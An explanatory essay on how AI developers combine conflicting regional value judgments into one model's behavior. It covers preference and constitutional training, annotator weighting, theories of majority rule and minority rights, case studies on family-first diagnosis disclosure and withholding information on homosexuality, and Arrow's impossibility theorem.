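# Combining local value judgments in one AI model without overriding minorities

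## How do local value judgments reach a model's behavior?

A large language model such as ChatGPT or Claude goes through two broad phases of training. In the first, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, after which it can continue almost any passage, even a vile one. In the second, the developer adjusts it to answer questions acceptably, which requires someone to judge which answers are acceptable. People in different places would agree on how to answer much of what users ask but disagree on some of it, so a developer with one model and users in many countries has to turn conflicting judgments into one set of behaviors. Any procedure for doing this is an aggregation rule. It combines many people's judgments into one result, which may be a ranking of answers, a list of principles or the behavior of a trained model.

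A value judgment is an opinion about how a model ought to respond where facts alone do not settle the matter. It is local when it prevails in one place or community but not in others. For example, *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 national youth survey in Malaysia in which 49% of respondents favored keeping the privileges of the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% favored equal treatment across race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% wanted to keep the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia, on the island of Borneo, wanted equal treatment. A developer therefore has no single "Malaysian view" to match on this question. Even the date of the country's independence has two defensible answers, 1957 for Malaya and 1963 for the federation that took in Sabah and Sarawak.

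### One question, three regions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad against their parents' wishes. Response x tells the user to decide for themselves. Response z sets out both views and asks which matters more to the user. Response y advises the user to seek the parents' agreement first. The developer asks 100 annotators, people who compare or rate model responses to supply training data, to each rank the three responses. The numbers are invented.

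| Region | Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 | x | z | y |
| B | 30 | z | y | x |
| C | 19 | y | z | x |

More than half of the people asked put response x first, but each region has a different favorite. A minority context is a place, community or situation whose prevailing judgment few people in the pool share. Regions B and C are both minority contexts here, but that depends on the pool as much as on the regions themselves. If the developer had recruited only in region C, everyone would have put y first. Real regions are never this unanimous, and in a real region C some people would much rather hear x. Political theorists call such a group an internal minority.

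### What developers collect

Most of the data on value judgments consists of people's comparisons or ratings of particular responses. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their rankings in writing.

People can also judge principles. A developer might propose the statement "The AI should encourage people to consult their family before a major decision" and let participants vote for or against it. Each vote applies to thousands of prompts, so developers need to collect fewer judgments. But the statement is vague enough that annotators in regions A and C could both vote for it and still want different answers to the question about the job.

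In a panel, which is slower, a small group hears evidence, discusses it and gives the developer a recommendation. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described less formal conversations with people from religious and other traditions. It hopes these might inform the values it trains Claude to have and the behaviors it chooses to test.

A vote on a principle or a panel's recommendation affects a model only after someone converts it into training data. Developers have two main ways to turn judgments into behavior, and they often use both on the same model.

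### Preference training

Preference training means fine-tuning a model on people's comparisons of its responses. The most common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes in three steps.

First, the developer samples two responses to a prompt and an annotator picks the better one. A typical dataset contains tens of thousands of these picks.

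Next, the developer fits a reward model, a learned function that gives every response a numerical score and stands in for human judgment during the rest of training. The usual assumption about how scores relate to picks is the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(y)$ is the score of response $y$, then

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be picked. If their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response is picked 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, it is picked 88% of the time. The developer searches for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable.

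Last comes policy optimization. The model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it produces each possible response to each prompt. The developer changes the policy to earn a higher average score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before this step. In the idealized case the result has a simple form:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the earlier policy and $\beta$ controls how far the scores can move the new policy away from it. A popular, simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

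The standard version doesn't record who made each pick. The reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score, so annotators from region A and region C both affect the same score. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. That assumption is fair for picking the clearer summary of an article, but poor for the job abroad. Fitting one score to conflicting picks amounts to holding a vote, with the voting rule set implicitly by the training objective.

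### Constitutional training

A constitution is a written set of principles that a developer uses to train an AI model or guide its behavior. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced training with a constitution at Anthropic to make a model harmless without human labels for harm.

The procedure begins with a model trained only to be helpful. The researchers give it prompts likely to elicit harmful answers, have it critique each answer against a principle drawn at random from the constitution, and then have it rewrite the answer. After several rounds, they fine-tune a model on the final versions. In the second stage, that model produces pairs of responses, and an AI model picks the response in each pair that better fits a principle. The researchers train a reward model on these choices, combined with human choices about helpfulness. The rest is the same as in preference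 training.

Drawing principles at random is a way of weighting them. With ten principles in the list, each one guides roughly a tenth of the critiques, and a developer who writes the same idea twice in slightly different words doubles its share.

Bai and colleagues chose only about ten principles, in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way. They thought that a larger set of stakeholders should rework such principles, and that developers should adapt them to the place where the model will operate. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a longer constitution that explains how Claude should behave and why. Claude now uses this text to generate training material, including conversations where the constitution is relevant, responses that follow it and rankings of possible responses.

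OpenAI's nearest counterpart is the Model Spec, a public document on intended model behavior. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Public input goes through the same process. After the 2025 survey, OpenAI turned participants' rankings and reasons into proposed rules, some drafted by a researcher and others by a reasoning model. Internal reviewers then adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. The project focused on preferences that participants shared, so a view particular to one country was unlikely to become a proposal.

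On this route, region C's judgment affects the model only if somebody writes it into the document, and the document will itself favor some judgments over others. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask the model to respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview." Applied to the job abroad, that phrase counts against y, but whether it favors x or z depends on how the model interprets it. A written constitution therefore leaves the aggregation problem unsolved. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the problem returns "one level up," where people have to agree on the principles and somebody has to settle conflicts between them.

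### Where judgments get combined

Developers make six choices in turning annotators' opinions into a model's behavior that affect whose judgment counts: whom they ask, what they show annotators, how they weight the answers, how they merge labels or statements, how strongly they optimize the model, and what they allow to vary at deployment.

Ideally, developers would collect value judgments from everyone a model affects. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that researchers have mostly recruited people through crowdwork services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. They suggest borrowing from the methods used to select representative citizens' assemblies. The choice of people affects how the model behaves. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues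 (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, then fine-tuned separate models on the ratings of different groups. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and the models trained on women's ratings improved on toxicity by 3.4 percentage points more than those trained on men's. One would expect men and women to differ on gender, so the gap may well be smaller on other topics.

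Raters can only favor responses they are shown. If the model that generates the candidates never writes y, raters in region C cannot choose it, however many of them the developer recruits. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem with its own survey, where staff selected the prompts beforehand and their selection shaped the feedback. The answer format also matters. Ali and colleagues reduced toxicity about 22% more with a five-point scale than with a yes-or-no scale.

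Developers can weight annotators' answers by headcount, so that the 51 annotators in region A count as 51% of the pool, or by region, so that they count as one region in three. Headcount is not automatically the neutral choice. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) presents a method that selects or reweights annotators before training to correct for skewed participation. (Sortition is selection by lot, as for a jury.) Good weights do not guarantee that the model represents each group fairly. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, one favoring an option by 80% to 20% and the other opposing it by the same margin. A model that attributes each group's view to the other matches the overall average of 50% but misstates each group's support by 60 percentage points.

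**How to merge labels or statements.** When several annotators judge the same response, the developer can keep every judgment, average them or record only the majority's. According to *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025), annotators in major open RLHF projects usually give graded answers, which the developer reduces to two or three categories, and reward-model training in effect averages the results. An annotator in region C who cares intensely about y then counts the same as one in region A who mildly prefers x.

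People often rate the same response differently, so the way their ratings are merged usually matters. In the study by Ali and colleagues, people who rated the same response differed 85% of the time, though that figure counts even a one-point difference on a five-point scale. Training models on all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than training them on majority labels. Keeping every rating also leaves more training examples, which may explain part of the gain, and lower toxicity doesn't measure how well a model preserves minority views.

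Chua and colleagues tested the loss more directly. They gave each of 107 prompts to three Malaysian participants, who marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so a procedure that keeps one winner would discard a response that most participants had accepted. But random acceptance at the participants' overall rate of 65% would have produced the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. The result therefore shows that picking one winner discards acceptable responses, but not that those responses belong to particular communities. The evidence for that is the participants' written reasons.

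Engineers may think of the strength of optimization, set by $\beta$ in the formula above, as purely technical, but it affects how often the model gives the answer a minority prefers. Suppose the earlier policy produces two responses equally often, and 51 of 100 annotators prefer the first. The fitted difference in score is the logarithm of 51/49, about 0.04. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the first response 51% of the time, which matches the split among the annotators. With the same annotator preferences, the figure rises to 60% at $\beta = 10$ and 98% at $\beta = 100$.

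A default is how the model behaves when neither the user nor the deployer (the business that builds a product on the model) has asked for anything else. OpenAI calls defaults "overridable starting points" and separates them from a smaller set of hard rules that no user or deployer can switch off. Askell and colleagues draw a similar line, and one of their defaults is to give balanced perspectives on controversial topics, which would produce an answer close to z on the job question. A developer can also use a conditional policy, which makes behavior depend on the user's region, community or stated values and leaves the developer with less to merge. But the user with the job offer has mentioned neither a region nor any values, so users in all three regions get the default unless the developer supplies that information some other way.

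## Which local differences should a shared model keep?

For the question about the job abroad, 51 of the 100 annotators want the developer to make x the default. This raises the question of whether region A may decide for regions B and C. Long before AI, political philosophers argued about when a majority may decide for everybody and what it owes to the people who lose.

### The case for majority rule

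If 51 of 100 annotators prefer x and 49 prefer z, giving everyone x goes against the wishes of 49 people, and giving everyone z goes against the wishes of 51. Majority rule disappoints the fewest people on any single two-way question. It also counts every vote equally and favors neither option in advance. Rules that require unanimity or a large majority tend to favor the status quo, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* points out. For an AI model, the status quo is whatever the developer last trained it to do, so if every region could veto a change, the developer's judgment would usually stand.

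The Rae-Taylor theorem extends the argument to a long series of votes. Suppose three people vote on many two-way questions, each person is equally likely to favor either option, and nobody's vote predicts anybody else's. Under majority rule, a person loses only when both of the others disagree with them, so each gets their way 75% of the time. If they drew lots for who decides each question, they would each get their way 67% of the time. If any change from the status quo needed all three votes, it would be 62.5%. People who don't know which side they will be on therefore have a selfish reason to choose majority rule.

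But people in one region often vote alike, and then they can predict quite well which side they will be on. Suppose 60 people and 40 people form two solid blocs that disagree on ten questions. Under majority rule the 40 lose all ten, for a total of 400 individual defeats. If the blocs took turns in proportion to their size, the larger would win six questions and the smaller four. The total would rise to 480 defeats, but nobody would lose every time.

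### Minorities that always lose

In *Democracy in America*, the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville observed that all parties in the United States of the 1830s accepted the majority's right to rule because each hoped to use it later. He thought some minorities have no such hope, because they could win over the majority only by giving up the point in dispute. His example was an aristocracy, which can't become a majority while it keeps its privileges. Few people today would say that aristocrats should sometimes get their way, so losing every vote doesn't by itself prove that a group has a just complaint.

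The legal scholar Lani Guinier, in *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, examined why Americans think it fair for the winner of an election to take everything. One reason is reciprocity. The majority treats the minority decently because some of its own supporters may later defect and leave it in the minority. Another is that voters who lose in one district have like-minded representatives from other districts. Neither reason holds if the same group is permanently the majority in every district. A single shared model also has no other districts where region C could win.

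Guinier proposed that the majority and minority take turns getting their way on particular issues. In *Lani Guinier and the Dilemmas of American Democracy*, Briffault (1995) agreed that majority rule is legitimate only if everyone has a chance to be in the majority. But he wasn't persuaded that her plan for legislatures was purely procedural, and he feared that it would invite outsiders to interfere in the legislatures' work. An AI developer would face a similar difficulty, because someone would have to choose which questions the minority wins. That choice matters because getting its way on forms of address would hardly compensate a community for losing on funeral rites.

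In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a minority of voters should always have a minority of the representatives, in proportion to its numbers, so that it has a voice even when it is outvoted. A model whose default is x gives region C a comparable voice if it describes C's view fairly.

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives a reason to take the comparison between a chatbot and a government seriously, even though a chatbot can't fine or imprison anyone. Mill thought that society can tyrannize without any law, through "the prevailing opinion and feeling," and that people find this harder to escape because it reaches further into the details of life. A model that gives the same advice to hundreds of millions of people influences them more like prevailing opinion than like a law.

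In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, the political philosopher Thomas Christiano (2011) derives both the majority's authority and its limits from public equality, the principle that people who disagree about justice must be able to see that their society treats them as equals. He argues that they can see this if everyone has an equal say in common decisions, a minimum of economic resources, and rights of conscience, association, expression and privacy. A majority that votes to violate the core of these rights destroys the equality that gave its vote authority. Christiano tests this with the case of a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If majority decisions always carried some weight, a large majority should outweigh so small a wrong, but he thinks it plainly doesn't.

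The *Democracy* entry applies his principle to persistent minorities, groups that lose on most questions because the same majority keeps outvoting them. Even a majority that tries to treat the minority well may never agree with it on what good treatment is. Abizadeh's *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* likewise argues that strict majority rule conflicts with political equality when a minority is persistent. But *When Should the Majority Rule?* (2025) warns that some limits on majorities subvert democracy. Giving one region a veto over every other region's default would be a clear example.

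Christiano's work also contains an argument for local variation that doesn't depend on anyone being a minority. He thinks equal votes are especially suitable where people have roughly equal stakes, as they do when nearly all their basic interests depend on the same laws, courts and schools. Users of a global chatbot don't live in such a "common world." An annotator in Berlin loses almost nothing if a model gives people in Kuala Lumpur different advice about their parents, so there is little reason to count the annotator's vote on that question.

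### Disagreements over facts, customs, morals and rights

People in different places also disagree about facts, and a majority vote is at best evidence of what is true. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each person's chance is 40%, the majority is wrong just as often. Neighbors tend to follow the same news and attend the same schools, so their errors are far from independent. If most people in a region believe that a vaccine causes infertility, the model should take this into account and address the belief, but it shouldn't agree with it.

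Some disputes, such as the date of Malaysia's independence, look factual but depend on a definition. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) separate disagreement about values from cases where a model lacks the information to answer responsibly. They gave four models 91 prompts that contained these problems or conflicts between objectives. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly. In one failure, a model gave a precise date without settling the definition it depended on. The researchers designed the prompts to expose such failures, so the failure rate in ordinary use is surely lower.

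Customs are practices that a community could replace with others without wronging anyone, such as how to address a professor or what to bring to a funeral. The model should follow local usage on these. A visitor who asks what to wear to a funeral in region C wants to know what people wear there, so a global average would be useless.

Moral questions are contested when informed people agree on the facts and still weigh the considerations differently. The job abroad and assisted dying are examples. Local variation is acceptable here within limits. A model might give more prominence to parents' wishes in region C than in region A, as long as it doesn't present either view as settled and gives the other when asked. Giving everybody z wouldn't be neutral either, because with z the model asks which consideration matters more *to the user*, and many people in region C would say that the decision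 belongs to the family. Bao and colleagues make a similar point about ChatGPT. They cite research finding that its cultural profile matches no real population, and argue that such a consensus can favor individual autonomy over collectivist norms when family and career conflict.

If Christiano is correct, a local majority has no authority to remove basic rights, so the model should behave the same way everywhere when those rights are at stake. But people also disagree about which disputes concern rights. A majority may describe a practice as custom when a dissenter experiences it as persecution. Anyone drafting a constitution for a model therefore needs criteria for marking a provision contested. They can't rely on the majority's description, and would do better to ask what the practice does to the people who object to it.

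### Relativism, pluralism and universalism

How much variation seems acceptable also depends on what one thinks morality is. Relativists hold that a moral judgment is true or false only by the standards of some group. Their best argument is that careful, informed people keep disagreeing about morals and have no accepted method for settling the matter, whereas disputes in chemistry usually end. If relativists are right, y may be correct in region C and x in region A. But they have trouble saying which group's standards count. A region contains families, congregations and generations with their own standards, and relativism gives no reason to prefer the region's. Relativism also doesn't support tolerance. If region A's standards require imposing x on everyone, a consistent relativist must accept that imposing it is right by those standards.

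Value pluralists, of whom Isaiah Berlin is the best known, think that some values are real for everyone but conflict, and that no common scale ranks them. Their best evidence is that even a good choice can leave something to regret. A daughter who takes the job may have chosen well, but she still loses time with her aging parents. Pluralism explains why regions A and C might both be reasonable. The main objection is that it gives no way to tell reasonable rankings from unreasonable ones. Defenders of almost any practice, however cruel, can describe it as a different balance between freedom and order.

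Universalists believe that some moral requirements bind everyone, whatever their society thinks. Their best argument is that people can be right to object to their own community's practices. A girl who asks why only her brother may go to school is rejecting local standards, not misunderstanding them, and relativists have no good account of how she could be right. The usual objection to universalism is that people who announce universal standards have often just generalized their own. The literary theorist Homi Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, quotes Kumkum Sangari on the "hidden exclusions" within liberal ideologies, which can reinforce divisions of race and gender. He adds that liberalism isn't very foreign to many postcolonial peoples. A developer should therefore doubt both that its own values are universal and that local critics must have imported theirs.

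Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the central task of AI alignment is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true moral theory. He explores three ways to find them. The first is to look for principles on which different traditions already agree, such as human rights. The second is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position or values. The third is to combine people's actual judgments through voting or a similar process.

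In the example, someone behind a veil of ignorance wouldn't know whether they would live in region A, B or C, or whether they would be a dissenter there. They would be unlikely to choose simple majority rule, which would let the largest region win every question.

Gabriel's approach inherits two old problems from democratic theory. First, people disagree about which procedures are fair, and voting on the procedure only shifts the disagreement to how that vote should be run. Second, relying on principles that everyone can accept has a drawback, which the *Democracy* entry describes in a criticism taken from Christiano. A believer who may appeal only to reasons that others share has to live in a society that falls short of what she thinks essential. It isn't obvious that she has lost less control than a person who lives under principles he rejects. These are serious objections, but a developer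 who set out to train a model on the true moral theory would be in a worse position, because it would have to choose the theory itself, and people who rejected that theory would have had no part in the choice.

### Protecting a community without trapping its members

A procedure that is fair between regions can still leave people within a region unprotected from their neighbors. In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka (1998) argues that individual rights alone don't secure justice for national minorities. For example, a government can encourage members of the majority to settle in a minority's homeland until they outnumber the locals, without violating anyone's right to speak, worship or vote. Minorities therefore need what he calls external protections, which limit the larger society's power over the group. He distinguishes these from internal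 restrictions, which limit the freedom of the group's own members in the name of tradition or solidarity. As a liberal, he defends many external protections but rejects internal restrictions on basic liberties.

The distinction applies easily to the example of the job abroad. Region C is asking for protection from region A if it wants y as the default for its own users. But if its leaders ask the developer to make the model refuse to give those users x even when they request it, the leaders are asking for power over them.

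Real arrangements often do some of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the recognition of religious courts in family law among the rights that minorities claim. Such recognition protects a community from the state's idea of marriage, but it may also expose a wife to rules she would not have chosen. In *Culture Constrains*, the legal theorist Janet Halley objects that Kymlicka rules out only deliberate restrictions on members and is too relaxed about predictable side effects. Her objection applies well to defaults. Perhaps nobody in region C intends to pressure a young woman who wants to leave, but if she gets the same advice from every phone in the region, to seek her parents' agreement, she will feel pressure anyway.

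In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the political theorist Susan Moller Okin saw a tension between equality for women and the preservation of endangered cultures. She argued that a practice that oppresses women doesn't become acceptable because it is central to a minority's way of life. When critics accused her of wanting to eliminate cultures, she replied in *Susan Okin Responds* that she opposed only special rights meant to ensure a culture's continuation, and that in most cases people using their individual rights would determine whether a culture changes. Her main concern was that group rights often give the powerful members of a group more control over the weaker ones.

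Okin recommended holding separate discussions with the women, especially the younger women, of any group whose spokesmen claim group rights. Bhabha replied that this smacks of "divide and rule." The sociologist Saskia Sassen, in *Culture Beyond Gender*, pointed out that men and women of a minority may both feel oppressed by the wider society, and that less discrimination against them might reduce the demand for group rights. Both replies give developers reason not to treat a community as a set of victims and oppressors, but neither justifies consulting only its leaders, because a council of elders asked what region C thinks will give the elders' own views.

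The hardest problem for Okin is women who say they are content. She thought some of them, such as Orthodox Jewish women who believe they have equal dignity with men, were "seriously deluded." Bhikhu Parekh found it patronizing to treat women who don't share the feminist view as indoctrinated. Whoever is right, a developer can't safely act on Okin's view. If it discarded annotators' answers whenever it suspected indoctrination, it would be replacing their judgment with its own. It can still keep other answers available to women who disagree with the contented ones, without deciding whether the contented ones are deluded.

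In *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1994), the legal philosopher Leslie Green extended the point from women to all internal minorities, such as the people in region C who would rather hear x. He argued that the reasons for protecting minorities from majorities also apply to these people, and with more force because they are exposed to two majorities. A gay member of a small religious community can lose out both to the wider society and to the community itself.

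The standard reply is that dissenters are free to leave. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas has argued that a community may live by illiberal rules as long as its members have the right to exit. Green thought that exit isn't enough, because people don't join a religion or a culture the way they join a club, and leaving can mean losing their family and much of their identity. Leaving a chatbot is far easier, since an adult can often open another one. The reply is weaker for a child with a school account, or in a country where the government requires every provider to apply the same filter.

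### A family that hears the diagnosis first

In parts of East Asia, southern Europe and elsewhere, doctors have often told a patient's family about a grave illness before, or instead of, telling the patient. Suppose a hospital in such a region uses the model to help doctors plan difficult conversations. A daughter asks her father's doctor not to mention cancer to him, and the doctor asks the model what to do.

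This request involves all four kinds of disagreement. The diagnosis is a fact. Who hears it first could be only a custom. How to weigh honesty against sparing a sick man distress is a contested moral question, and a patient's control over his own treatment is a basic right. The answer depends mostly on what the father wants. If he has said that his children should handle such matters, following the custom respects his choice, and a model that insisted on telling him directly would impose a foreign ideal of autonomy. But if he has asked for the truth, his family has no standing to overrule him, however common the practice is.

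Usually nobody has asked the father how much he wants to know or whom else to tell. The doctor could ask him now, but where doctors turn to the family only when the news is bad, the question itself may reveal that it is bad. A hospital can largely avoid this by asking every patient on admission, before there are any results. The model could suggest that policy, and in the meantime help the doctor talk to the daughter and gently find out what the father would want. It shouldn't help write a false diagnosis or get his consent to chemotherapy under another name, because he can't consent to a treatment if he doesn't know what it is for.

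Family-first disclosure is a legitimate custom when the patient can change the default, and an internal restriction when he can't. The model should also treat a hospital's location as weak evidence of what a patient wants. An immigrant in region C may want to hear everything, while a patient in London may have come from region C and prefer not to.

### A majority that wants information withheld

Suppose most people in a region regard homosexuality as immoral and want the model not to discuss it there. The plans for a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates raise this issue in practice.

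The regional majority has a stronger argument than its critics usually allow. A foreign company that few people in the region can influence is bringing in answers that reflect other people's votes. Many theorists hold that political communities have a right to organize themselves according to their own values, and that right is worth little if it covers only decisions outsiders approve of. Parents also have a real interest in what their young children read. The developer could reasonably agree if the majority asked only that the model not raise the subject unprompted, or that it describe the local religious view accurately and without contempt.

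However, the regional majority isn't entitled to have the model withhold the information from people who ask for it. Part of it is factual, such as how to prevent HIV infection, what the local law prohibits, and that medical bodies don't regard homosexuality as an illness. The ban would also mainly affect the majority's own neighbors and children, so it is an internal restriction even if its supporters present it as a defense against foreigners. Gay residents are an especially clear case of a persistent minority, because they are few everywhere and can't expect to become a majority. Without the information, they can hardly use the freedoms of conscience, expression and association that Christiano thinks the majority's own authority depends on.

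Age limits are harder to judge, and it helps to check whether they treat same-sex and opposite-sex relationships alike. A rule that keeps sexual material from young children, whatever the sex of the people in it, can be a legitimate local choice. If a rule lets a model tell a twelve-year-old that a man and a woman can fall in love but not that two men can, it has little to do with age.

But if the developer refuses to comply and the government blocks the model, gay residents may lose access to everything else it offers, including medical advice. That could be a reason to comply with the law, but it doesn't make the majority's demand legitimate. A developer who complies can at least have the model tell users that local rules prevent it from answering, so they know to look elsewhere. Some local variation would serve the minority. Where the police prosecute gay people, the model should be quicker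 to warn about legal danger and should avoid keeping a record of the conversation.

### Tests of legitimacy, and where they conflict

A developer deciding whether to keep a local difference can put five questions to it:

1. Do the people who want the difference have a greater stake in it than the outsiders who would overrule them?
2. Does it leave the facts alone?
3. Does it respect basic rights, including access to the information people need to use them?
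4. Can a user who disagrees get the other answer by asking?
5. Has the developer heard separately from the people whom the difference puts at a disadvantage?

Developers can use the question about stakes to decide whom to consult, but not to decide whose judgment should prevail. Bao and colleagues include as legitimate stakeholders both groups whose welfare or rights a decision affects and groups with a relevant institutional role or authority. By that definition, the father, his daughter, his doctor, the gay teenager and the ministry that wants the filter all have standing.

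Stakes and rights can also conflict. Region C has the largest stake in its own defaults, but a list of basic rights written partly by outsiders limits what it may choose. If region C wrote the list alone, it could leave out its dissenters' rights. Even an agreed list wouldn't prevent every conflict, since the economist Amartya Sen proved that guaranteeing people a very small private sphere can conflict with preferences that everyone shares.

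Listening to people may not protect them, either. Women in region C might tell the developer, separately and sincerely, that they want the model to tell wives to get their husbands' permission to travel. Their support is a reason to let any woman choose that setting for herself, but not to apply it to her neighbor, who may be one of the few who disagree.

In cases like these, the interests of the individual who asks should usually come first, because people can ignore an unwelcome answer they asked for but may never learn of one that was withheld. This argument is weaker when a custom survives only if nearly everyone takes part. Suppose a community with a small language wants the model to answer its schoolchildren only in that language. Each child who switches to the majority language gains something, but if enough of them switch, the rest lose the people they could have spoken the small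 language with. Quebec restricts the use of English for a similar reason. Letting every user opt out respects each child's choice, but it may deny the community the external protection that Kymlicka thinks it is owed.

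## What do the impossibility theorems of social choice rule out?

When regions share one default, the developer needs a rule for combining their judgments. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules, is best known for proofs that no rule has every desirable property. Some writers take these proofs to show that nobody can align one AI model with many different people.

Majority voting has problems with as few as three options. In the example of the job abroad, x beats both other responses because 51 of the 100 annotators live in region A. Suppose the developer instead recruits equally from the three regions, and people in region C rank the noncommittal response z last.

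| Region | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | z | y |
| B | z | y | x |
| C | y | x | z |

Two regions prefer x to z, two prefer z to y, and two prefer y to x. Whichever response the developer picks, two thirds of the annotators prefer the same alternative to it. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. An option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes is now called a Condorcet winner, and this table has none.

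### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. He studied rules that take everyone's ranking of the options and return one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions on such a rule:

1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. It always returns a proper ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
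3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking (unanimity).
4. The collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
5. It has no dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference becomes the collective preference whatever the others want.

No rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people, but majority voting meets them all with only two options.

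In *Logic and Social Choice Theory*, Endriss (2011) gives a short proof that uses rankings like those in the table. A group is decisive if the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever all the group's members do, however everyone else ranks them. By unanimity, the whole population is decisive. The proof shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

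Suppose regions A and B together are decisive and both prefer z to y. The collective ranking then puts z above y. If it also puts x above y, region A has prevailed alone, because both other regions prefer y to x. If it doesn't, z must be above x, and region B has prevailed alone, because both other regions prefer x to z.

A group that prevails alone on one pair of options is decisive on every pair. Suppose region A prevails alone on x over y, everyone in A ranks the responses x, y, z, and everyone else puts y above both x and z. The collective ranking has x above y because A prevails, and y above z because everyone agrees, so it must have x above z. The others may rank x and z either way, so by independence A gets x over z whatever they think. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, so one of the two regions is decisive. Repeating the argument on smaller and smaller groups within that region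 eventually leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

The theorem is not specifically about minorities. In the original example, majority voting produces a clear winner and no cycle, and region C still loses.

### What each way out gives up

Most familiar voting rules give up independence. Conitzer and colleagues describe giving it up as the general lesson for anyone who wants to combine rankings without dictators or vetoes. The Borda rule, for example, ranks each option by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative, so the order of x and z can depend on where people put y.

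Giving up independence isn't obviously a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to independence by the political scientist Gerry Mackie, using the American presidential election of 2000. Independence would require the collective ranking of Bush and Gore to ignore what voters thought of Nader, even though he was on the ballot and therefore relevant.

Without independence, though, a developer has many rules to choose from, and the choice can change the result. Conitzer and colleagues give 23 ballots on three options for which three well-known rules produce three different winners. Under some rules, adding a duplicate option can also change the winner. In another of their examples, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian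 restaurant wins with the most first-place votes. Language models often generate several near copies of one response, so this could easily happen in training data.

**Richer information.** Arrow let people submit only rankings, because he thought it meaningless to compare the strength of different people's preferences. A developer who asks annotators to grade responses as good, acceptable or bad drops that restriction. With an odd number of people, ordering the options by median grade meets all five conditions, once the conditions are restated for grades. But people have to mean the same thing by each grade. If they can differ widely over where "acceptable" ends and "good" begins, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem similar to Arrow's applies. Numerical scores have the same weakness. Sen proved that measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't avoid the impossibility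 unless the scores are comparable between people.

The median also gives minorities little protection. In the original pool, if all 51 annotators in region A call x good, x's median grade is good, however bad everyone else thinks it is.

**Restricted preferences.** A developer can give up the first condition if some combinations of rankings never occur. In the original example, the responses fit on a line from x through z to y, and everyone likes a response less the further it lies from their favorite. The economist Duncan Black proved that when preferences are single-peaked in this way and the number of voters is odd, majority voting never cycles and the median voter's favorite wins. That favorite is x with 51 annotators from region A, but would be z with equal numbers from each region. Region C's ranking in the new table breaks the pattern by putting the middle response last.

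How often real judgments cycle is an empirical question. In *Social Choice Theory*, the philosopher Christian List writes that cycles are probable in large groups if every combination of rankings is equally likely, but that even small systematic departures from this can make them much rarer. He also cites evidence from deliberative polls consistent with the idea that discussion brings preferences closer to being single-peaked.

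**Randomization.** The second condition requires one fixed ranking, which a model doesn't need if it varies its answers. It could follow a randomly drawn annotator each time, giving x 51% of the time, z 30% and y 19%. More refined methods, such as maximal lotteries, calculate the probabilities from head-to-head votes. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, because any one answer leaves out something relevant. But if the model randomizes, two sisters with similar job offers could get opposite advice.

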